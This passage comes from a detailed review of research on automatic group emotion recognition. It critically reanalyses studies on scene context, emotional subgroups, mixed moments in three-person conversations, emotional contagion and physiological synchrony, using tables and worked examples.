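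For the language part of the system, the researchers asked a language model such as ChatGPT for words that convey each kind of group emotion. The words for positive emotion include "joy", "unity" and "solidarity". The system converts each word to numbers with GloVe, an existing table that gives words with similar uses similar numbers. It then links the words to their label in a graph and passes information along the links to produce one description per label.

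Finally, the system measures how similar the descriptions of the picture and the words are and scales the combined features accordingly. An extra term in training rewards the system for matching pictures and words with the same label.

The researchers trained and tested the system on three datasets and give results with and without the object stream:

| Dataset | Test pictures | Faces and scene | Faces, scene and objects | Best earlier system listed |
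|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAF 2.0 | 2,065 | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| GAF 3.0 | 4,346 | 81.3% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| GroupEmoW | 1,589 | 91.1% | 91.2% | 90.5% |

Adding objects to faces and scene barely changed the system's overall accuracy on the two larger datasets. On GroupEmoW, the difference was one picture. On GAF 3.0, accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.6% on positive groups but fell from 77.7% to 68.4% on neutral groups.

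The researchers also removed parts of the system and measured the effect on GAF 2.0:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Faces, objects and scene, simply combined | 74.4% |
| With a standard attention network to merge them | 77.7% |
| With the scene also guiding the faces | 78.7% |
| With emotion words joined on | 77.8% |
| With emotion words matched to the picture (full system) | 80.3% |

Most of the gain came from a better way of merging the same visual evidence. Adding the words without matching them to the picture made the system worse. The paper reports a 2.4-point gain from matching, measured from that worse version. Compared with the best version without words, adding and matching the words gained 1.6 points, or about 33 pictures.

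It is hard to know whether the 1.6-point difference is a real effect, because the 2025 paper gives only one figure for each version. When Guo and colleagues trained their four-stream network ten times on GAF, the results ranged from 77.1% to 79.1% by chance alone. Repeated runs of each version would resolve this with little extra work.

The word lists are also the same for every picture, so they contain no evidence about any particular group and can only help the network organise the visual information. They probably help most with strong emotions. The paper suggests that ambiguous words are one reason the system does poorly on neutral groups.

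### Predicting members, group and event together

Most datasets in this field have one label per picture. *Gems* adds several layers of labels to VGAF, the collection of five-second YouTube clips, to study how the layers relate. The new version, VGAF-GEMS, has labels for emotion, valence and arousal for each person in each frame and for the group. Each clip is also labelled with one of ten situations, such as quarrelling, funeral or show, and one or more situational emotions, such as anxious or enthusiastic.

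Software produced the first draft of the member and group labels, and people corrected it. In a trial with 100 videos, they corrected the member labels in 67% of frames. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.63 for members' emotions and 0.80 for the group's emotion. The higher agreement on groups fits the finding that people can summarise a set of faces without remembering each one. But annotators who start from the same draft will agree partly because of the draft.

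The GEMS model combines a network's description of each face with Video-ChatGPT's answers to written questions about the interactions, the place, the event and the relationships between people. It converts the answers to numbers first, then predicts all the group and event labels at once from the combined data. Video-ChatGPT also generated GAViD's descriptions. Training used 2,661 clips and testing used 766.

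| Version | Group emotion (9 classes) | Group valence (CCC) | Group arousal (CCC) | Situation (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V, a general model with no training on the task | 33.9% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 13.0% |
| GEMS, visual input only | 9.8% | 0.51 | 0.005 | – |
| GEMS without its final attention module | 9.5% | 0.03 | 0.09 | 6.5% |
| GEMS, complete | 55.3% | 0.10 | 0.76 | 15.5% |

The paper's text gives 54.8% for the complete model, but its results table gives 55.3%. Two of the reduced versions did worse than guessing, which would be right about 11% of the time with nine classes. These versions probably failed to train properly, so the jump from 9.5% to 55.3% is weak evidence that the attention module is important.

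The valence results go against the paper's conclusion that group emotion depends more on context than on faces. The visual-only version tracked group valence far better than the complete model, though the complete model did far better on arousal. Each version was run only once, so neither result is strong evidence.

The model identified the situation correctly in only 15.5% of clips and the emotion of individual members in 26.6%, but the group's emotion in 55.3%. It therefore can't be inferring the group's emotion by first identifying the situation and what each member feels. It may be predicting the group's emotion more directly, or the group labels may be easier to guess because a few of them are very common.

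The labels are more valuable than the model because they would allow a test that none of these studies ran. Researchers could predict the group label from the human labels of the members, then add the setting and see whether the prediction improves. Since people would have labeled the faces, the setting could not help by making up for software that misreads them, and any improvement would have to come from something the member labels leave out.

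### Is the setting a shortcut?

Gupta and colleagues justify scene streams on the grounds that a photo taken at a funeral most likely shows a negative emotion and one taken at a wedding a positive one. The obvious objection is that such a system recognises the type of event instead of the emotion.

Software can recognise the events. Guo and colleagues trained nearly the same graph network to sort pictures into eight types, including birthdays, weddings, protests and football matches, and it was right 91.6% of the time. GroupEmoW's pictures came from searches for many of the same events. If the event were enough to predict the label for nine pictures in ten, as in the invented example of birthday parties and riots, a network that recognised the event 91.6% of the time and ignored the people would match the label on at least 82% of pictures. The whole-picture network scored 81.2%. This doesn't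 prove that it relied on the event, but it isn't evidence that it used anything else.

A direct test of the setting's influence would hide either the people or the setting. Ghosh and colleagues hid the setting to study cohesion. They cut the people out of their backgrounds and trained on the cut-outs, and the mean squared error rose by about 0.10, from about 0.85 on whole pictures. The background therefore matters for how bonded a group looks, though not overwhelmingly. In the same study, training one network on cohesion and emotion together raised its accuracy on group emotion from 65.4% to 85.6%. That gain is surprisingly large for the same pictures and needs to be replicated.

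Hiding the people would show how much a system can do with the setting alone. *EmotiCon* (2020) describes a system by Lee and colleagues that does something similar for one person's emotion. The system covers the face before passing the picture to the context stream, so its two streams can't use the same evidence. In the group systems described above, every scene stream receives the picture with the people in it.

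The standard reply to the objection is that people use the setting too. In the experiment with crowds pasted onto different backgrounds, the scene changed how viewers judged the same faces. Ghosh and colleagues asked 102 people to rate the cohesion of groups in 24 pictures and give reasons, which included "trophy" and "winning" as well as "happy" and "angry". If the goal is to predict a viewer's impression, the trophy is a legitimate cue.

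The reply is much weaker if the goal is to find out what the members feel. The setting then works as a prior expectation, which is useful on average but unhelpful in the exceptions. Suppose nine in ten birthday parties are happy, and software is three times as likely to read the faces as unhappy at an unhappy party as at a happy one. If it reads the faces at a party as unhappy, the odds in favour of "happy" fall from 9:1 to 9:3, so "happy" is still the best guess, with a probability of 75%. That guess is right for most parties with this reading, but it overrides the correct reading at the unhappy ones, where the host would most want to know.

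## Groups whose members feel different things

When members of a group feel different things, a system that outputs a single label must either report the emotion of only some members or output "neutral", which may describe nobody in the group.

The probabilities behind a group's label don't show how many members feel each emotion. Suppose a system looks at a class of ten students and outputs 0.6 for positive, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for negative. Because the system learned from one majority label per picture, 0.6 is its estimate of the chance that annotators would call the whole class positive, not the share of students who are happy. It could output the same numbers for ten students who all have the same faint, ambiguous smile.

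Some of the field's theory assumes that a group's members come to feel the same way. Huang and colleagues cite a definition in which members influence one another through contagion and empathy until their emotions become consistent. By that definition, a group whose members continue to feel different things has no group emotion to recognise.

Engineers often treat emotional differences within a group as noise. Zhu and colleagues point to a photograph with a single label in which one man smiles and the man in the middle doesn't. They count such differences as a kind of uncertainty, along with blocked faces and bad lighting, and try to stop them from degrading the network's predictions. The bell curve they use for each face represents uncertainty about that face, not differences between people.

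The LG-GER system by Khan and colleagues is trained on pictures that record different emotions within a group. The marks on these pictures can be positive, neutral, negative or ambiguous, so one picture can contain both a cheerful face and an angry one, and the network learns to predict all but the ambiguous marks. But when the researchers teach the system which descriptions go with which emotion, they keep only the descriptions that match the label of the whole picture. In use, the system outputs only one of three labels.

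### How people divide a picture into emotional subgroups

Veltmeijer, Gerritsen and Hindriks (2022), in *Automatic Recognition of Emotional Subgroups in Images*, tried to detect emotional subgroups instead of averaging emotion across the whole group. Members of an emotional subgroup belong together socially and share an emotion that others present do not. The researchers argue that subgroups are a good level of detail for a crowd, because one label hides too much and a separate reading for every person would clutter the screen. Combining a program that finds social groups with one that recognizes facial expressions may not be enough to find these subgroups, since emotions can split a social group or unite several. In a fight, members of both sides may be equally angry.

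The team chose 171 photographs: 78 from GAF 3.0, 75 from HAPPEI and 18 from EMOTIC, a collection of pictures of people in context. Each had at least four detectable faces, a mixture of expressions, and at least one person who was not standing and posing with others. Three women aged 22 to 27, with no expertise in the subject, did three tasks in a fixed order:

1. Mark who belongs together socially.
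2. Mark the emotional subgroups and give each one an emotion.
3. Label every face as positive, neutral or negative.

The annotators identified the social groups first so that judgements about emotion would not influence the grouping. This probably worked only in part. They reported using facial expressions to find the social groups in 157 of the 171 pictures and distance in only 64, so the groups were already partly based on emotion.

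All three annotators agreed on the emotion of 81.8% of the faces, with a kappa of 0.77. They all agreed on the emotional subgroups in only 27 pictures (15.8%). Two of the three agreed in another 71 pictures, and no two agreed in the remaining 73.

That result looks worse than it is because two annotations matched only if they had exactly the same subgroups with the same emotions. The images average about seven faces, which makes 21 pairs of people who may or may not belong together. The paper also reports full agreement on social groups in 96.7% of images, but no whole number out of 171 images gives that percentage, so the figure is probably a percentage of face pairs.

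If the annotators agreed on 96.7% of pairs and 81.8% of faces, and their disagreements fell at random, they would agree on everything in about 12% of pictures. Real disagreements probably cluster in the difficult pictures, which would raise that figure. Even so, much of the gap between 81.8% and 15.8% comes from requiring the annotators to agree on everything in a picture.

Veltmeijer and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to people using different strategies. They identified three, which an invented example can illustrate. Two friends, A and B, sit at one table, and three colleagues, C, D and E, sit at the next. Everyone is smiling except E.

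| Strategy | What the annotator does | Emotional subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | Splits each social group by emotion | A and B positive; C and D positive; E neutral |
| Emotion-based fusion | Joins social groups that have the same emotion | A, B, C and D positive; E neutral |
| Group-based fusion | Gives the whole social group its majority emotion | A and B positive; C, D and E positive |

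Group-based fusion does to one table what a three-class label does to a whole picture, and E's straight face disappears.

Summation accounted for 62% of the annotations on the 98 pictures where at least two annotators agreed, and the three strategies together accounted for 94%. When an annotator uses summation, the emotional subgroups follow exactly from her answers to the other two tasks, which cover what each member felt and who belonged with whom. In these cases, software could compute a divided group's emotions from its members' emotions if it also knew the social ties.

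Each annotator labelled the faces last and may have matched them to the subgroups she had just drawn, which weakens this evidence. The pattern was also less clear when ten new annotators labelled 22 of the pictures, chosen because they had brought out all the strategies. The three strategies together accounted for 71% of the new annotations, and summation alone for 45%.

Only 53 of the 1,166 labelled faces in the pictures and three of the 268 emotional subgroups were negative, so the annotators were mostly separating people who were smiling from people who weren't. Picking out the aggressive part of a crowd, one of the uses the researchers propose, is a different task that these pictures barely test.

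### Clustering the faces

The software that Veltmeijer and colleagues built used only the 98 pictures with an agreed answer. It works in four steps:

1. A detector finds the faces.
2. A network trained on single faces gives each one a probability for six emotions. The software adds up fear, disgust, sadness and anger as "negative", and counts happiness as "positive".
3. It describes each face with five numbers: the probabilities of negative, neutral and positive, and the face's horizontal and vertical position as a fraction of the picture's size. It multiplies the positions by 1.5 to make up for having only two position numbers and three emotion numbers.
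4. A clustering method puts faces with similar numbers into the same subgroup.

The researchers tried two clustering methods. K-means places a chosen number of centres, assigns every face to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its faces, and repeats until nothing changes. Hierarchical clustering starts with every face in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It then uses the clusters from just before the merge across the largest distance.

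A small calculation shows how emotion and position compete. Suppose A smiles at the left edge of a picture, B sits next to A with a straight face, and C smiles at the right edge. Their horizontal positions are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.95, they are at the same height, and the network is certain about every expression. The squared distances are

A to B = 1² + 1² + (1.5 × 0.10)² ≈ 2.02

A to C = 0 + (1.5 × 0.90)² ≈ 1.82

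The software would therefore join the two smiling people at opposite ends of the picture before it joined the neighbours, which is emotion-based fusion. If position had twice the weight, the distance from A to C would be 7.29 and from A to B only 2.09, so the software would join the neighbours first.

In the experiments, giving position more influence improved the grouping by at most 0.02 on the researchers' scale but lowered the accuracy of the emotion labels by up to 16 percentage points. Emotion alone identified the subgroups fairly well, as expected for pictures chosen for their mixed expressions.

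### Scoring a predicted division

To score the software's division of a group, the researchers compare it with the human answer. For each division, they mark every pair of faces 1 if the two are in the same subgroup and 0 if not. The Hamming distance is the number of marks that differ, divided by the square of the number of faces, so zero means a perfect match.

Suppose the true subgroups among four people are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the software predicts {1, 2, 3} and {4}.

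| Pair | True | Predicted | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Three pairs differ. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the distance is 6/16 = 0.375.

This measure can favour a useless answer. Software that put each of the four people in a separate subgroup would be wrong about only two pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4), for a distance of 4/16 = 0.25. That is lower than the distance for the prediction above, which misplaced only one person. Putting everyone in a single group would give a distance of 0.5.

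The next table gives the main results. The emotion column shows the share of faces whose subgroup received the right emotion. The combined error is the square of the average distance plus the square of the share of wrong emotions.

| Method | Extra evidence | Hamming distance | Emotion accuracy | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | None | 0.36 | 57.2% | 0.32 |
| K-means | Face size | 0.36 | 57.4% | 0.31 |
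| K-means | Gaze direction | 0.36 | 53.3% | 0.35 |
| Hierarchical | None | 0.35 | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| Hierarchical | Face size | 0.35 | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| Hierarchical | Gaze direction | 0.34 | 57.7% | 0.30 |

The scores don't really support Veltmeijer and colleagues' conclusion that a few numbers per face can represent human perception reasonably well. The average distance of 0.34 is nearly as large as the distance in the four-person example. The paper gives no score for putting each person in a separate group or everyone in one group, so it is unclear whether the clustering beats either. For emotions, always answering "neutral" would probably score only a few points below the paper's 57.7%, because 52% of the faces in the full set of 171 pictures were neutral.

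The face reader was a large part of the problem. It was right on only 60.8% of faces before any clustering, and no grouping method can do much with readings that inaccurate.

Adding gaze direction, measured as how far the head is turned to the left or right, improved hierarchical clustering slightly. But this version was the best of ten tested on the same 98 pictures, so the gain may be luck. People watching the same thing tend to face the same way, but two people in conversation face each other, so this feature is misleading for them.

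*Small Groups, Big Insights* (2024), Veltmeijer's doctoral thesis, continues this work with other kinds of data. One system detects violent subgroups in surveillance footage and locates them in the frame. Another uses sound to determine whether a crowd consists of one subgroup or several. For security staff, the location of a violent subgroup is more useful than an emotion label for the whole crowd.

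### Marking divided moments in conversation

A photograph can't show when a group divides or how long the division lasts. *Multimodal Temporal Modeling for Continuous Group Emotion Recognition in Multi-party Dialogues* (Iwata, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) studies this in 36 conversations from TEIDAN, a collection of recorded three-person discussions. Twelve groups, mostly students from the same laboratory, each discussed three topics for about six minutes per topic. Every participant had their own camera and microphone.

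Five annotators watched the recordings and marked four things:

- the group's arousal, from −2 to +2
- the group's valence, from −2 to +2
- Mixed Arousal, for moments when members' energy differed and no single level fitted the group
- Mixed Valence, for moments when positive and negative emotions were both present and no single value fitted the group

The annotators decided where each mark began and ended, using only what had happened up to that moment. Unmarked moments counted as 0 (not mixed). The annotators still had to give one arousal value and one valence value during moments they marked as mixed.

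Iwata and colleagues then turned the marks into a "soft label" for every second, which keeps the annotators' disagreements instead of settling them by a vote. For each of the five classes from −2 to +2,

share of class *c* = (1/5) × sum over the five annotators of [seconds that annotator marked as *c*]

Suppose two annotators mark valence +1 for the whole second, two leave it at 0, and one switches from 0 to +1 after 0.4 seconds. The share of +1 is (1 + 1 + 0.6)/5 = 0.52, and the share of 0 is 0.48. A majority vote would record only +1.

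These shares show differences among the annotators, not among the group members. If one person laughs while two look bored, all five annotators might still mark the group as 0, and the soft label would show no division. The Mixed marks are meant to record such differences among members.

The annotators agreed poorly on when a group was mixed. Iwata and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is stricter than the Cronbach's alpha that Prabhu and colleagues reported. Agreement was 0.30 for arousal and 0.36 for valence. These values are low partly because two people who notice the same change a second apart count as disagreeing. For the Mixed marks, agreement was about zero (−0.05 for arousal and 0.07 for valence).

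For each conversation, the team then dropped any annotator whose total time marked as mixed was at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average. That removed one of the five annotators in all 36 conversations for Mixed Arousal and in 27 for Mixed Valence. Agreement rose to 0.27 for Mixed Arousal and 0.10 for Mixed Valence, though the latter was still barely better than chance. Some of the rise is automatic, because the rule removes people for marking much more or much less than the others.

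The definition of "mixed" may be part of the reason. Annotators must judge both whether members differ and whether the difference is too large for one value. Two annotators could notice the same lone smile and disagree about whether it makes the group mixed.

The conversations were also calm and friendly. Valence was 0 about 85% of the time and negative less than 1% of the time, and each Mixed mark applied roughly 6% of the time. As in the photographs, when a group was divided, usually some people were amused and others were not.

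### What laughter reveals about averaging

TEIDAN already had notes of who laughed and when, so Iwata and colleagues could compare the group labels with each member's laughter. The table shows the average labels by number of people laughing at once. The last column, calculated from that number alone, gives the spread among the three members if a laughing person scores 1 and anyone else scores 0.

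| People laughing | Seconds | Arousal | Valence | Mixed Arousal | Mixed Valence | Spread of laughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,024 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,531 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 618 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 222 | 0.86 | 1.11 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |

Group valence behaves much like an average. It rises from 0.08 when nobody laughs to 1.11 when all three people do. If each person contributed equally to that increase, valence would be 0.42 with one person laughing and 0.77 with two. The actual values are 0.34 and 0.77. In the researchers' regression, valence increases by 0.32 for each additional person laughing (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.36). Although the annotators judged the group as a whole, the number of people laughing nearly reproduces their average rating.

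In the same table, when two of the three are laughing, the group's valence is well above neutral, but annotators marked its arousal as mixed about a third of the time. A system that reported only the valence would not show that one person wasn't joining in.

Mixed Valence closely follows the spread of laughter in the group. It is equally high when one or two people laugh, and low when nobody or everybody does. This kind of division can also be computed from the individual members, but not by averaging.

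Mixed Arousal doesn't fit as well. It is highest when two of the three people laugh, although the spread is the same when only one does. This may be because one quiet person beside two who are laughing looks more left out than one person chuckling beside two who are listening. Mixed Arousal is also as high when all three laugh as when one does, perhaps because one person is laughing helplessly while another is being polite. Counting laughs can't capture that difference, but measuring how hard each person laughs might.

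The figures for mixed moments have no margins of error, and all three people laughed together for less than four minutes in total. The annotators could also see and hear the laughter, so the table links it to how the group appeared, not to what its members felt.

Differences in feeling are also hard to detect during silence, for the same reason. Annotators marked arousal as mixed 0.3% of the time during silences of a second or more, compared with 5.8% otherwise. Three people who have stopped talking after a disagreement may feel very different things but show little that an observer can mark.

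### Why errors are larger in mixed moments

Iwata and colleagues trained a model to predict the group's arousal and valence each second. For each participant, one existing network turns the video into 768 numbers per frame, and another turns the sound into 1,024. The model combines all three people's numbers into one list of 5,376. A transformer, a network that can relate any moment in a sequence to any other, processes the last 20 seconds of these lists and outputs a probability for each of the five classes.

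Joining the lists end to end keeps each member's data separate, so the model could in principle detect that one person differs from the other two. But the model then works only with groups of exactly three, listed in a fixed order.

Training penalises predictions by how far their probabilities are from the soft label, so when the truth is +2, a prediction of +1 is penalised less than one of −2. The model can therefore learn to put probability on two opposite classes. But the main scores use only the probability-weighted average of the five classes. A prediction split evenly between +1 and −1 averages 0, the same as a prediction that the group is certainly calm. The model never predicts the Mixed marks, which the researchers used only to analyse its errors.

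The model did well on the six test conversations, with a CCC of 0.81 for arousal and 0.83 for valence. Sound alone gave 0.72 and 0.82, and video alone gave 0.53 and 0.68. These scores can be high even though the annotators often disagreed, because the model predicts the average of five people's ratings, which is steadier than any one person's.

It did worse when the group was divided. The researchers called a second "high mixed" if the Mixed value was above 0.3.

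| | Seconds | Mean absolute error | F1 for positive moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, low mixed | 2,002 | 0.101 | 0.654 |
| Arousal, high mixed | 124 | 0.278 | 0.407 |
| Valence, low mixed | 2,042 | 0.126 | 0.658 |
| Valence, high mixed | 84 | 0.259 | 0.545 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive moments the model finds with the share of its "positive" predictions that are right.

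The model's error was larger in mixed moments, by 0.177 for arousal (95% CI 0.126 to 0.232) and 0.134 for valence (95% CI 0.087 to 0.188). Iwata and colleagues suggest that the model may respond too strongly to a striking emotion shown by only some members, even when annotators did not base the group's value on it. They also suggest that the labels may be less reliable in these moments, because annotators had to choose one value after deciding that no single value fitted.

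No one has tested either explanation, though the data would allow it. If the model overreacts to one person's laughter, its arousal predictions for mixed moments should be too high more often than too low. If the labels are the problem, the five annotators should disagree more about arousal in mixed moments than in others.

The errors in mixed moments might also be larger because those moments are lively, rather than because the members differ. Arousal is 0 nearly 90% of the time, so a model that stays close to 0 will usually be close to the truth. Mixed moments mostly occur during laughter, when the group's arousal is well above 0. Comparing mixed moments with equally lively ones in which everyone joined in would settle this. The F1 scores come closer to such a comparison because they cover only positive moments. They were also lower in mixed moments, but chance could explain the differences.

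The test was also small. All six conversations came from two groups, some of the participants also appeared in the training data, and the researchers trained each version of the model only once. They warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow as a result. For the question of whether a group's emotion can be computed from its members' emotions, the most important gap is that TEIDAN has no emotion labels for individual participants. The Mixed marks show when annotators thought the members' emotions differed, but not what each member felt.

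### Systems that give more than one answer

The next table shows several ways to describe a divided group, using a class of ten in which six students are amused (+1), three are calm (0) and one is upset (−1).

| Type of output | Answer for the class | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Three-class label | Positive | That anyone is calm or upset |
| Label with a Mixed mark | Positive, perhaps mixed | How the class is divided |
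| Mean and spread | 0.5 and 0.67 | How many students are upset |
| Shares of members | 60% positive, 30% neutral, 10% negative | Who sits with whom |
| Emotional subgroups | For example, two amused tables, one calm one, and one upset student | How strongly each student feels |

The shares of members showing each emotion look like a classifier's probabilities, but they require a reading of every member and a different calculation. They are the easiest of these outputs to add to a system that already scores each face, because the system only has to count the results.

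Few systems have tried any of this. Iwata and colleagues compare their work with seven earlier studies and mark only one, by Prabhu and colleagues, as explicitly addressing divergence. That study found that members' signals tend to diverge when the group's emotion is neutral and converge when it is extreme. This is another reason not to assume that every "neutral" group is calm.

*Gems* has the most outputs, and its situation labels allow one clip to be both "anxious" and "enthusiastic". The trained model reached 55.1% accuracy on these situational emotions, compared with 52.2% for a general model with no training on the task. The paper does not explain how it scores a clip that has two right answers. It also seems to use the usual training method for choosing a single class, which would waste some of the detail in the labels.

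In research on conversation, *Beyond Single Emotion* (2025) allows several emotion labels for one remark, on the grounds that forcing a single label makes emotions harder for models to tell apart. These labels describe one speaker's mixed feelings, not differences between people. Three people could each be torn between hope and worry and still all feel the same way.

Iwata and colleagues want future datasets to label both the members and the group. The extended YouTube clips in *Gems* already have both kinds of label, with a kappa of 0.70 for the members' valence. Without new recordings or a new model, researchers could sort those clips by how much the members' valence varies, then check whether their average valence predicts the group's label less well as the variation grows. If the average predicted the label nearly as well for divided groups as for united ones, division would matter much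 less to the label than psychologists expect.

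## How members influence one another and how group emotion changes

People pick up one another's moods, so group members who feel different things at one moment may feel much the same a few minutes later. Averaging members' emotions treats each one as a separate reading. How well averaging works over time depends on how strongly members affect each other and how fast their emotions change.

### What one cheerful person does to a group

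The clearest evidence that moods spread comes from *The Ripple Effect* (Barsade, 2002), a laboratory study of managerial decision making. A trained confederate of the experimenter posed as an ordinary participant and acted out one of four moods, which were pleasant or unpleasant and high or low in energy. The mood spread to the other members, according to both their own reports and the ratings of outside observers.

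Barsade found that a mood's pleasantness and energy did not affect how much it spread, though she had expected some moods to spread more than others. People who caught a positive mood cooperated better, had less conflict and thought they had done the task better.

Since the experimenter decided how the confederate would behave, the influence must have run from the confederate to the others. An ordinary recording doesn't show who influenced whom, because two people who smile together may have affected each other or may have heard the same joke.

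How contagion changes a group's average emotion depends on who influences whom. In a hypothetical group of four, one member starts at a valence of +1 and the others at 0.

| | Start | Everyone moves 20% of the way to the average | Only the other three move, 20% of the way to the cheerful member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful member | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Each of the others | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
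| Spread | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Members' emotions converge by the same amount whether influence is equal or one-sided, but the group average changes only when it is one-sided. A confederate who keeps up an act is one example of one-sided influence, and a confident boss may be another. Software that reads the faces afterwards gets the right average either way, but a forecast based on how people felt when they arrived is right only if everyone influences everyone else equally.

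### Trained on people alone, tested on people in company

Being with others can also change how people show emotion, which is a problem for systems trained on the faces of people who were alone. Mou, Gunes and Patras, in *Alone versus In-a-group*, recorded 16 people watching short films alone and longer excerpts in groups of four. Their software tracked 49 points on each face and described how the skin around them looked and moved. For each ten-second clip, a classifier then labeled each person's arousal as high or low and valence as positive or negative, without using information about the others.

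The table gives F1 scores for people the classifier had not seen in training. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Trained on people | Tested on people | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Alone | In a group | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| In a group | In a group | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| In a group | Alone | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| In both settings | Alone | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| In both settings | In a group | 0.59 | 0.61 |

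A classifier trained on solo viewers did hardly better than guessing when tested on the same kind of viewers in groups, while training on groups and testing on solo viewers worked somewhat better. In ten repetitions with balanced samples, the first approach scored 0.49 for both arousal and valence, and the second scored 0.55 for arousal and 0.58 for valence. Mou and colleagues suggest that people in a group sometimes behave as they do alone and sometimes talk to the others, so group recordings contain more kinds of behaviour to learn from.

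The group and solo settings also differed in ways other than company. Participants watched different films in each, so that nobody saw the same film twice. Three people labelled the group clips, but only one labelled the solo clips. The cut-off between high and low arousal was 0.4 for groups and 0.5 for solo viewers. Any of these differences could make a classifier trained in one setting fail in the other.

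*Alone vs In-a-group*, a longer study by Mou, Gunes and Patras, used the same four film excerpts in both settings but with different people in each. This time, training on both settings together barely lowered the scores on group clips. The best face description scored 0.67 for arousal and valence, compared with 0.68 after training only on group clips. This study had 3,584 group clips and the earlier one had 576, so the earlier failure may have been partly due to a lack of data.

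The same study trained software to tell whether a person was alone or in a group. The software was right 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the type of data it used. Mou and colleagues conclude that people behave differently in groups. That is probably true, but the software analysed the middle of the frame for solo viewers and a quarter of the frame for group members, so it may partly have recognised the camera set-up.

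### Reading one person from another's face

If members influence each other, one member's emotion should be partly predictable from another's face. Mou, Gunes and Patras tested this on the group recordings in *Your Fellows Matter*. They first compared the emotion labels of people sitting next to each other with the labels of people from different groups, then trained an LSTM to predict one person's emotion from 20 seconds of another person's face. The scores are concordance correlation coefficients (CCCs).

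| Comparison | Same group: arousal | Same group: valence | Different groups: arousal | Different groups: valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How closely the labels of two people match | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.319 | 0.325 |
| Predicting one person from the other's face | 0.384 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.257 |

Because all the groups watched the same films, pairs of people from different groups serve as a control. These pairs still had a similarity of about 0.32, presumably because they were reacting to the same scenes. Sitting together added about 0.2. Much of the similarity between people who sat together therefore seems to come from the film.

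Contagion is a plausible source of the rest, but people in one group also shared a room and an occasion, and one person's remark could amuse all four without anyone catching anyone else's mood. The design can't show who influenced whom, because it compares the two people over the same 20 seconds.

A neighbour's face is a poorer guide to a person's emotion than their own face. In *Alone vs In-a-group*, a similar network using each person's own face scored 0.65 for arousal and 0.70 for valence. The network using the neighbour's face reached about 60% of those scores.

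Mou and colleagues also looked for shared behaviour by leaving the tested person's whole group out of training instead of just that person. The score for the best face description fell from 0.68 to 0.64 for valence and from 0.68 to 0.67 for arousal, while scores for the other descriptions changed by 0.02 or less. Leaving out a group also removes three more people from the training data, which would lower the scores slightly even if group members shared no behaviour.

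Mou and colleagues propose using neighbours' emotions to estimate that of a person whose face is hidden. On average this should be more accurate than ignoring that person, but it fails for anyone who feels differently from the people around them. If a lone unhappy guest's face were hidden between cheerful people, the software would label that guest cheerful too. The group would then look more united than it is, and no later step could detect the mistake.

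### Hearts and skin in step

A camera cannot record some of the signals people share. In *Group Synchrony for Emotion Recognition using Physiological Signals*, Bota, Zhang and colleagues used skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and the variation in time between heartbeats. When two people's signals rise and fall together, researchers call it physiological synchrony.

Their method guesses one person's emotion from the labels of the other members, giving more weight to members whose bodies are in step with that person's:

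guess for the person = sum over the other members of [synchrony with that member × that member's label]

A label is +1 for high arousal or positive valence and −1 for low arousal or negative valence, and the sign of the sum gives the answer. The researchers tested the method on AMIGOS, which includes the film-watching groups of four, and on K-EmoCon, which contains ten-minute debates between two people. The table shows F1 scores, in percent and averaged over the two classes, for the best version of each method.

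| Data | Others' labels, weighted by synchrony | Others' labels, equal weights | The person's own body signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGOS, arousal | 72.2 | 71.3 | 59.4 |
| AMIGOS, valence | 81.2 | 81.1 | 66.4 |
| K-EmoCon, arousal | 52.6 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| K-EmoCon, valence | 65.1 | 64.9 | 73.7 |

In Bota and colleagues' results, weighting the other members' labels by synchrony added less than one point over weighting them equally, even though the weighted figure is the best of many combinations of signals and similarity measures. This suggests that nearly all of the predictive performance came from the labels themselves, although Bota and colleagues conclude that synchrony contains useful information about emotion.

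This is unsurprising given the arithmetic. The three other members had identical labels in about 70% of the AMIGOS windows, so no set of positive weights could change the result there. When they split two to one, the result matches the minority label only if that member's weight exceeds the other two combined. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 and labels of +1, +1 and −1, the sum is 0.3, which still matches the majority. The actual weights varied little, so the method was close to a majority vote.

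The comparison with the person's own signals is also uneven, because one method uses human judgements of three people watching the same film and the other uses sweat and heartbeats. Copying labels from a different group at the same point in the film would show how much the person's own companions matter, but the paper doesn't include that test.

Valence in the debates was the exception, where the group method did clearly worse than the person's own signals. With only two people, the method has just the partner's label to use, and it either copies or reverses it. About 92% of the valence labels in K-EmoCon are positive, so always answering "positive" would be right more often than the group method, which was right 90% of the time. Bota and colleagues suggest that two people may be too few to create a shared atmosphere, that watching films together may encourage contagion more than conversation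 does, or that one partner's label is a noisier guide than three partners' labels.

The method needs labels for the other members whenever it runs, so it can't yet work from sensors alone. It also doesn't control for pseudosynchrony, in which unrelated signals appear to move together by chance. Other researchers check for this by pairing recordings of people who never met. If those pairs look as synchronised as real ones, the synchrony is not evidence of influence.

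### Why separate clips can't show change

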